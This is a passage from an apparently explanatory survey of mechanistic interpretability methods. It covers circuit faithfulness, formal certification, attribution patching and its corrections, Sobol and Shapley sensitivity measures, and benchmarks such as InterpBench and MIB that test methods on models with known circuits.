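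In the 14 comparisons where the answers always varied enough to measure both the criterion and sensitivity, the criterion moved reliably every time, while sensitivity changed reliably in only three. A prompt alone can move a boundary this much, so experimenters should keep the prompt the same when they compare an intact model with an altered one.

### Subcircuits of a tiny XOR network

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has only four standard inputs, and many rules get all four right. One rule outputs 1 when the inputs differ by more than 0.5, and another outputs 1 when exactly one input is above 0.5. If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the two rules give different outputs for a quarter of the pairs. For example, for the pair (0.4, 0.7), the first rule outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

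In a toy demonstration from 2026, experimenters looked for the same ambiguity inside trained networks. They trained tiny networks on XOR, with two hidden layers of a few neurons each, and checked every possible subcircuit. Several matched the network on all four standard inputs, and some of these used different neurons. Adding noise to the inputs made all the subcircuits disagree with the network to some extent but didn't clearly separate the best two. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10), didn't clearly separate them either.

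How much the boundaries differed depended on how much noise the network was trained with. In a network trained on noisy inputs (with a standard deviation of 0.2), the two best subcircuits had boundaries close to the network's own and to the ideal one. In a network trained with almost no noise (0.001), the best two had very different boundaries away from the four standard inputs. One was more robust to noise, while the other did better on inputs outside the usual range. The boundaries probably differed because training with so little noise constrains the network only at the four points, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely accidental.

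The experimenters then returned to the first network and intervened on individual neurons. When they set neurons inside the subcircuits to normal values, one candidate followed the network's changes slightly better than the other. Extreme values were less informative, because the neurons' outputs level off and most subcircuits passed. When they gave extreme values to neurons outside the subcircuits, both candidates stopped matching the network. The first candidate was better on average, but not by enough to decide between them.

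Swapping activations between different inputs, both inside and outside the subcircuit, favoured the same candidate more clearly, but several versions with the same neurons and different connections remained tied. The demonstration shows that agreement on every standard input can leave the boundary undetermined, even in a network small enough to search completely. It compares only one network of each kind, so it can't show how common these ambiguities are.

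### Certifying a whole region

Testing individual inputs always leaves gaps between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a formal verifier to check a whole region of inputs at once, including those in the gaps. For example, for non-smokers aged 52 to 64, the small model's age part outputs between 0.2 and 1.4, so the score is between −1.3 and −0.1. This proves that the model flags none of them, including people at untested fractional ages.

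To compare a circuit with the full model, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins the two into one larger network with shared inputs. In the copy that represents the circuit, everything outside the circuit stays fixed, at zero in the main experiments. The verifier then tries to prove that

|G(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where G and C are the model's and the circuit's scores for the correct class, and δ is the tolerance. The region contains every image whose pixels all differ by at most ε from those of a sample image. The search for a circuit starts with the full model and tries to remove one part at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the agreement.

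Suppose a candidate circuit for the small model leaves out the under-50 unit, and an experimenter tests it on people aged 55, 58 and 60. The circuit matches the model exactly at those ages. A verifier that covers all ages within ten years of them would find a difference of 0.5 at age 45, so the circuit would fail with a tolerance of 0.2. But the circuit and the model give the same answers throughout that range. They first disagree just below 45, where the model flags smokers and the circuit doesn't.

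The study tested four vision models, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). It compared certified circuits with circuits from the same search when it checked only the sample images:

| Model | Parts | ε | Sampled circuits that failed | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time to certify |
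|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 80.8% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 53.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 72.4% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 90.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second each. The failure rates leave out the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier timed out. All the certified circuits passed because the search accepted only removals that the verifier had approved.

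These failure rates look worse than they are. The search checked each sampled circuit on only three images, and checking slightly altered images as well might have led to fewer failures. A failure also means only that the scores differ by more than the tolerance somewhere in the region, and the answer may still be the same. In a separate test on MNIST, the circuit had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. Only 27% of sampled circuits failed, although the test didn't check whether a third class could overtake both.

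Certifying a larger region also requires a larger circuit. When ε was 0.05 on MNIST, every sampled circuit failed. The certified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, so they didn't simplify it much.

The same method can certify a circuit against replacing the activations outside it with any values that the model produces on images in the region. Depending on the model, 42–62% of the circuits found with zero ablation failed, as did 37–67% of those found with mean ablation. Certification took up to 90 minutes per circuit on average.

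These guarantees don't yet extend to language models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers GPT-2 small, but it certifies that small edits to the dataset won't change which parts a search selects. It doesn't certify that the circuit agrees with the model across a region.

### Boundaries in language models

Few studies locate a boundary in a language model and then test which components produce it. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), one of the clearest and earliest examples, studies the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. For a war that started in 1732, the probabilities of the two-digit end years should change sharply at 32.

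They ran 10,000 sentences and made a grid showing the average probability of each end year for each start year. They also used two scores. The first is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score on this measure without using the start year at all. The second score, cutoff sharpness, is designed to catch this:

p(start year + 1) − p(start year − 1).

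GPT-2 scored 81.7% on the first measure and 6.0% on the second.

To test their circuit, Hanna and colleagues made minimal pairs by changing the last two digits of each start year to 01. They gave the original sentence to the circuit and the altered one to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff sharpness was 8%. The circuit therefore keeps the cutoff at the start year, though the cutoff is slightly sharper than in the full model. When they swapped the two sentences, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured invalid years.

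Several components of the circuit affect the cutoff. The attention heads pass on the start year, and the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of later years. The MLP in layer 11 raises mainly the scores of the first 50 or so years after the start year, which limits the length of the war the model predicts.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which this circuit matches GPT-2 worst. They combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs. The worst pairs had a late start year, such as 94, in the original sentence and an early one, such as 01, in the replacement. This makes sense because only five valid end years remain after 94, while nearly all are valid after 01. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer, so the large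 divergences didn't mean that the answer had switched.

More recent work has moved a boundary in larger models without tracing it to a circuit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested 44 open models on yes-or-no questions about whether to take an action. Each question had a computed score for how strongly the evidence favoured acting, and the boundary was the score at which a model answered yes half the time. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, moved this boundary without changing the weights. Training a model to imitate the steered version of itself then made the shift permanent, with no significant change in sensitivity.

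The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too willing, so accuracy alone would have made the intervention's effect confusing. The experiment shows that changing activations can control where the answer switches. However, a steering vector isn't a subgraph, and the result doesn't identify the components that normally set the boundary.

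## Sensitivity analysis: how much each part matters

The slope that determines how far a decision boundary moves is also the simplest measure of sensitivity. In the small model, it is 0.1 per year above age 50 and −0.1 below. This is a local sensitivity, a derivative that measures the effect of a tiny change at one input. A global sensitivity describes a whole population, usually as the share of the output's variance that comes from one input or part.

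Averaging the derivative over the population gives a poor global measure of how much age matters. Half the population is below 50 and half is above, so the negative and positive slopes cancel and the average is zero, which wrongly suggests that age has no effect. Averaging the absolute value gives 0.1, compared with 0.05 in the rival model, where risk rises steadily with age. By this measure age matters twice as much in the real model, although age spreads people's scores equally widely in both. The individual derivatives are more informative, since a negative slope at age 40 is enough to refute the rival model.

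### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a specific and possibly large change, replacing an activation a with its value a′ from another input. The effect is M(a′) − M(a), where M is the model's output score as a function of that activation. Every replacement needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which take 64,982 forward passes per input by Méloux and colleagues' formula for exact edge effects. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

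Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It starts from the Taylor expansion

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)·∇M(a) + ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, or slope in each direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Keeping only the first-order term gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

One forward pass on each input gives a and a′ for every component. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives every ∇M(a). The method therefore needs three passes per pair of inputs, however many components the model has.

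The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between a and a′. For example, it correctly predicts that patching the over-50 unit's output from a 70-year-old into a run on a 50-year-old adds 2 to the score.

Patching the age itself can move it across the bend at 50. Suppose we change a 52-year-old's age to 30. The slope at 52 is 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1 × (30 − 52) = −2.2. The age part's output actually rises from 0.2 to 2, a change of +1.8, so the estimate has the wrong sign and the wrong size. Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing where to patch. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after their activation function rather than before it, because the rest of the model is then closer to linear.

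### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

The standard correction is to average the gradient along the whole path from a to a′ instead of taking it at one end. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, to measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. Applied to a patched activation, it gives

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a)·∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

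This is an equality, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the way from 52 to 30, the slope is 0.1 for two years and −0.1 for twenty. The average slope is about −0.082, and multiplying it by −22 gives the correct +1.8.

Researchers approximate the integral with a few points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines this approximation with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the first-order estimate to every edge. The resulting method, EAP-IG, uses five evenly spaced points, including the clean input but not the corrupted one. In the small model, these would be ages 34.4, 38.8, 43.2, 47.6 and 52. The slope is −0.1 at four of them and 0.1 at the other, so the estimate is 1.32, which has the right sign but is too small. Ten points would give 1.76.

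EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its score, which EAP can't. EAP takes its gradient at the clean input, where the divergence between the model's output and itself is zero. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would rate every edge as unimportant.

To save computation, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' token embeddings and runs the whole model on each blend. This changes all the activations together, whereas the equality above assumes that only the patched one changes. This may be why EAP-IG's total estimation error was not consistently lower than EAP's when Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. But EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the real effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the real one, though EAP-IG generally did better among the top 50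 or so.

Whether a circuit works can depend on those top edges. On subject-verb agreement, EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

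In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute some of EAP-IG's errors to flat stretches of the path. For one edge on the indirect-object task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They replaced the straight line with a path that adapts to the model's gradients, which improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7%. But if only one activation moves, a flat stretch should contribute nothing, because the score isn't changing there. In that case, the error arises because too few of the five points fall where the score does change, and using more points would also help.

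### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching is mostly a way to choose candidates for real patching, which exposes any false alarms. Components it misses are a bigger problem, since finding them would mean patching everything. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of misses.

The first is saturation, where the function is flat at the current activation but not farther away. The over-50 unit outputs 0 for a 45-year-old and has a slope of 0 there, so the estimated effect of any change in age is zero, but changing the age to 70 would raise the output to 20. Attention heads saturate too. A head turns its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1, and when one weight is close to 1, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights. A large change might still redirect the head's attention completely.

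The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP*, addresses each cause separately. For saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point onward, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer so that any effect the layer carries can't cancel an opposing one. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates.

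They tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on Pythia 12B, where the prompt named a city and asked for its country, the saturation fix produced most of the improvement for attention components. Among neurons, the three worst misses that the cancellation fix corrected had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes. The cancellation fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

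AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a way to bound the size of any missed effect. They patch random sets of the components outside the top candidates and test the null hypothesis that at least one of them has an effect above some threshold. Because the test starts by assuming that a large effect was missed, a small sample doesn't give false reassurance. However, the test requires the effects of components patched together to roughly add up.

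### Comparing the estimates with real patching

More recent comparisons show that accuracy varies widely between models and components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and real effects on 100 indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP, which needs the same amount of computation. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient calculated by treating some quantities as constants, including attention weights and the scale in LayerNorm. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

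*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison in two robot-control models. The correlation between attribution patching and real patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instructions, but the real effect was negative. Validating the method only on GR00T N1.7 would not have revealed its failure in π0.5.

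Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried restoring the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a). They compute it with one additional backward pass per component, without building the whole matrix H. For large changes, they divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, and measured the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Five of the combinations illustrate the variation:

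| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia 410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
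| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too expensive |

Unlike EAP-IG, this integration changes one head at a time, so it should become exact with enough points. Either ten points are far too few for the factual prompts, or something else makes the estimates differ from the patching results. Adding points requires a lot of compute, since even ten would take about 25 GPU-days per task in the 8-billion-parameter model.

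A single corrected step made the estimates worse for Pythia 410M on the indirect-object task because the change was too large for the expansion. The correction wouldn't help in the small model either. The slope is constant on each side of 50, so the second derivative at 52 is zero and the estimate stays at −2.2. Five steps would give 1.32, because most of them start below 50.

These errors can change which components enter a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task. It ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose flagging estimates as unreliable when the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. At their recommended threshold, this test flagged 89% of the components in Pythia 410M whose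 estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many estimates for the same prompt are wrong in the same direction. They patched 256 neurons per layer, combining a representative sample with the neurons that had the largest estimated effects. They then shifted the estimates for all the other neurons by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17–26% in Gemma 2 9B and 14–18% in Qwen3 32B, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

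Both approaches already found the ten largest effects almost perfectly in Gemma, so the correction mainly improved the estimates for less important neurons. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75–79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

### Shares of variance and Shapley values

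Sobol indices are a global measure. They divide the variance of an output Y among inputs X₁, …, X_k that vary independently. The first-order index is the share of variance that an input accounts for by itself, and the total index adds the share from all its interactions with other inputs:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y),

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y).

In the small model, the age part's output is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so its variance is 1/3. The variance of smoking is 1/4, and the score's variance is the sum of the two, 7/12. Age therefore has a first-order index of 4/7, and smoking has 3/7. Each part's total index equals its first-order index because the score just adds the two parts.

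The rival's output has the same spread, so its indices are identical. A variance share measures how much the output changes as age varies, but not in which direction or at what ages, so it can't establish the shape of a function.

Interactions appear if we analyse the flag instead of the score. Smoking determines the flag for people whose age part is between 0.5 and 1.5, and otherwise has no effect. Age alone accounts for half the variance in the flag and smoking alone for a quarter. The remaining quarter comes from their interaction. It counts towards both total indices, so these add up to more than 1 (3/4 for age and 1/2 for smoking).

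Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit so that the shares always add up. Let v(S) be the value that a set S of "players" achieves together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, over every order in which the players could join:

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of players. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which uses words and image patches as players, lists the four properties that single out this formula. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

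When v(S) is the variance that a set of inputs explains, each interaction is split equally among the inputs involved, a case of the link between the two measures discussed in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). In the small model, this gives:

| Output | Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Age | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
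| Score | Smoking | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Flag | Age | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Flag | Smoking | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | one altered run per component, for each pair of inputs |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, for all components |
| AtP* | the same, plus less than two forward passes and up to one backward pass per layer |
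| EAP-IG with five steps | about five times as much as EAP |
| Sobol indices for k inputs | N(k + 2) runs with a standard sampling design, where N is often in the thousands |
| Exact Shapley values for k parts | 2^k runs per input |
| Sampled Shapley values | about k runs per input for each random order |

Computing exact Shapley values for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs per input. Researchers therefore approximate them by sampling orders in which to add the heads, or by using a method such as KernelSHAP, which fits an additive model to the values of sampled sets of heads.

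### Sobol indices inside a network

The meaning of a Sobol index depends on what the experimenter varies and which output they measure. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, masked regions of an image to find which ones affect a network's prediction. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) altered images in several ways at once and used a single neuron's activation as the output. The resulting indices describe what the neuron responds to, not how much it contributes to the network's answer.

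To measure contributions, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, intervened on the components themselves. They treated each layer's attention block and MLP in GPT-2 small as a separate component, for a total of 24. For each of three tasks, they matched 500 prompts with similar ones, swapped in each component's activation from the matching prompt at the last token, and calculated

T_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2·Var(Y)),

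where Y is the logit difference. For independent inputs, swapping in a random value makes this formula equal the total Sobol index. They also calculated T_zero, which uses zero ablation instead of a swap. The two interventions require 24,000 altered runs per task.

On factual recall, the first layer's MLP ranked first of the 24 by T_swap, but only 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits and 13th by AtP*. In one example, GPT-2 correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but "Yahoo" fell to 95th place after a swap from a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival.

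Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. When both the subject and the relation (such as ownership or location) differed, the MLP's T_swap was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. T_swap for the attention block in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject. This comparison controls what changes between the prompts, which the ranking alone doesn't do, so it is good evidence that the first MLP carries information about the relation and the later attention block carries information about the subject.

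They also interpret the sign of T_swap − T_zero. If the difference is positive, they conclude that the component carries content, because the wrong content does more harm than none. If it is negative, they conclude that later computation mainly depends on the component being present. The second conclusion is wrong for the age part of the small model, which does nothing except carry information about age. Random swaps give 4/7 and zero ablation gives 8/7, so the difference is negative, but only because zero ablation also shifts the average score. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation, which gives 2/7, makes the difference positive.

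Guo and colleagues treat any index above 1 as a warning, so the 8/7 would count as one. None of their factual-recall results exceeded 1, and they repeated the comparison with mean ablation as a check. Activations in a real network also depend on one another, so the 24 indices don't divide up the output's variance as they would for independent inputs.

### Shapley values for neurons, heads and layers

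*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated Shapley values for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Its algorithm concentrates sampling on identifying the highest-scoring filters. Removing the top 30 essentially destroyed the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. This shows that the 30 filters are necessary as a group, but not what any of them computes.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) scored the attention and MLP layers of several language models and found that a few early layers scored far higher than the rest. In Llama 3 8B, they were the first attention layer and the first two MLPs. Removing one of these "cornerstone" layers could reduce performance to random guessing. A layer that prepares the input for everything after it would get a high score on almost any task, so a high score is weak evidence that the layer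 does a job specific to one task.

The important parts can seem to be elsewhere when studies measure smaller components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated values for the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school-level maths problems. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. This is compatible with the previous result because the two studies concern different models, tasks and sizes of component, and this one leaves out MLPs. It also used an approximation based on pairs of heads, which can miss effects that need three or more heads together.

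### Rankings, contributions and interactions

A sensitivity score can support a claim that one part matters more than another, but only for a given population and output. If everyone scored by the small model were between 45 and 55, age's share of the output variance would fall from 4/7 to 1/13, and smoking would matter much more, even though the model hadn't changed. A ranking based on gradients also needs checking against real interventions, at least for components near the cut-off.

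A claim about the size of a contribution needs a measured effect and a stated comparison, such as "Changing this person's age from 52 to 30 adds 1.8 to the score." A Shapley value is harder to interpret because it averages over many partly ablated models. In the models with two copies of the age part, zero-ablating both copies lowers agreement from 100% to 50%. Each copy therefore has a Shapley value of 25 percentage points, whether the model takes their maximum, minimum or average. When the model takes the maximum, this is better than single ablations, which give each copy zero credit, but the value doesn't show whether the model needs both copies or only one.

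To find that out, the experimenter has to measure the interaction directly:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

In percentage points, I is −50 for the maximum, +50 for the minimum and 0 for the average. In this example, a negative value means either copy can replace the other, and a positive value means both are needed. Sobol indices can't distinguish these cases, because an interaction's share of variance is never negative. Measuring I for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint ablations per input, plus 144 single ablations, and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

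## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

When a circuit in GPT-2 passes a faithfulness test, either the circuit is right or the test is too easy to pass, and nobody knows GPT-2's mechanism well enough to tell which. Researchers can check the test by running it on a model whose mechanism they know. A good test should accept the right circuit and reject wrong ones, and a good search method should find the right one.

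The small model can serve as an example. Suppose everyone in its population were between 50 and 70, so that the under-50 unit always output 0. Of the model's six edges, the two into and out of that unit would then be outside the circuit, and the other four would be in it. If a search method scores every edge, its AUC is the share of pairs (one edge inside the circuit and one outside) that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Here there are eight pairs:

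| Edge score | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that change when resampling the edge | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Share of answers that change when zeroing the edge | 5.5 of 8 | 0.69 |
| Size of the edge's weight | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |

Zeroing the edge from age to the under-50 unit gives a misleading result. The unit receives an age of 0 and outputs 50, which adds 5 to the score and flags everyone. The edge therefore looks as important as any in the circuit, although it never matters for this population.

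### Compiled transformers

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler determines which component carries out each step, Miller and colleagues and Shi and colleagues knew the right circuits for their compiled models. *Tracr* also suggests replacing components of a trained model with compiled ones to test whether researchers understand the original components.

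Compiled models look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share the same neurons. A search method might do well on such a model just by looking for nonzero weights. The compiler also can't produce anything close to a full language model.

### Training a model to follow a chosen circuit

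To get more realistic models, Gupta and colleagues train a network to follow a known algorithm. They assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, and then train the network on three goals at once:

- It should give the right output.
- Its output should match the algorithm's after a swap. The experimenters take the value of one step on a second input, insert it into the algorithm's run on the first input, and do the same with the assigned component in the network.
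- Its output should stay correct when they resample a component that has no assigned step.

They added the third goal to an earlier method. Without it, a network can pass every swap test while its unassigned components do part of the computation, as happened in the networks they trained with the earlier method.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 models. The algorithm is a compiled program for 85 of them and a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit for the other. In the 17 models examined most closely, resampling a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers, and usually none.

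The circuits are only approximately known. Training resamples one component outside the circuit at a time, so it could miss two that can substitute for each other. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all the components outside the circuit together, accuracy fell sharply in some models, especially those that output a number. In one, only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original, although 84.1% stayed within 0.25. They attribute these drops partly to the strict tolerance and partly to the unusual activations that a large ablation creates.

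Zeroing single components was also misleading. In one model, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of answers when zeroed. One possible reason is that training lets such a component add a constant to the output, which resampling preserves and zeroing removes.

The models checked for realism had weights distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network than those of a compiled one, and the search algorithm ACDC also behaved more as it does on an ordinary trained network. But the models are very small and each does only one task. Their gradients are also unusually small, perhaps because training continued until the models passed every swap, and such small gradients could put gradient-based search methods at a disadvantage.

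Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison that relied mostly on published circuits, the two had performed about equally well. Geng and colleagues also used semi-synthetic models to show that the wrong circuit can get a higher faithfulness score than the right one.

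### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for comparing methods on larger models. One of its two tracks covers circuit searches on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The final test set is private, and its indirect-object sentences use names that don't appear in the public data.

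Each method supplies circuits of many sizes. If f(C_k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, so 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 when they contain up to half the model's edges, and 1 when they contain more. The method's CPR is 1.1, which is higher than the 1 a perfect match would get, but its CMD is 0.1.

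Mueller and colleagues estimate these areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only about a tenth of that range, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would still get a CMD of 0.1 or less. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about small circuits, which researchers most want to explain.

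The benchmark also includes one model trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, for which the score is the AUC over edges. The results for a selection of methods were:

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2, indirect object | CMD, Qwen, indirect object | CMD, Llama, easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| EAP with mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
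| EAP with matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs is the best method overall, with several close competitors. But on the known circuit it only ties with information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without intervening on the model and has far worse CMD scores. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit, with an AUC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it used fewer examples and tested each edge separately. Noise from a small sample should pull an AUC towards 0.5, though, so it wouldn't explain a score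 this low. One known circuit isn't enough to establish a different ranking, but these results are a reason to doubt that the method that finds the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the mechanism.

Later entries improved the scores, but there was no clear winner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from several search methods, which raised the CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with varying inputs. Another discarded edges whose effects changed sign between resamples of the data. This lowered the CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The published results include no scores on the known circuit for any of the new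 methods. More recently, Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama's five tasks, counting easier and harder science questions separately. It had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

The benchmark's other track tests claims about what a part represents. The experimenter proposes an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and looks for activations that act as one of its variables. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations using the proposed algorithm as a guide, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable, and Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods failed or the models have no such variable. Testing the methods on a model built to carry the one would help distinguish these explanations.

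In the later competition, non-linear versions of alignment search scored even higher. When the variable was a city's continent in Llama, the average success rate rose from 75% to 83–84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so a higher score may mean only that the test is easier to pass.

### Published circuits as an answer key

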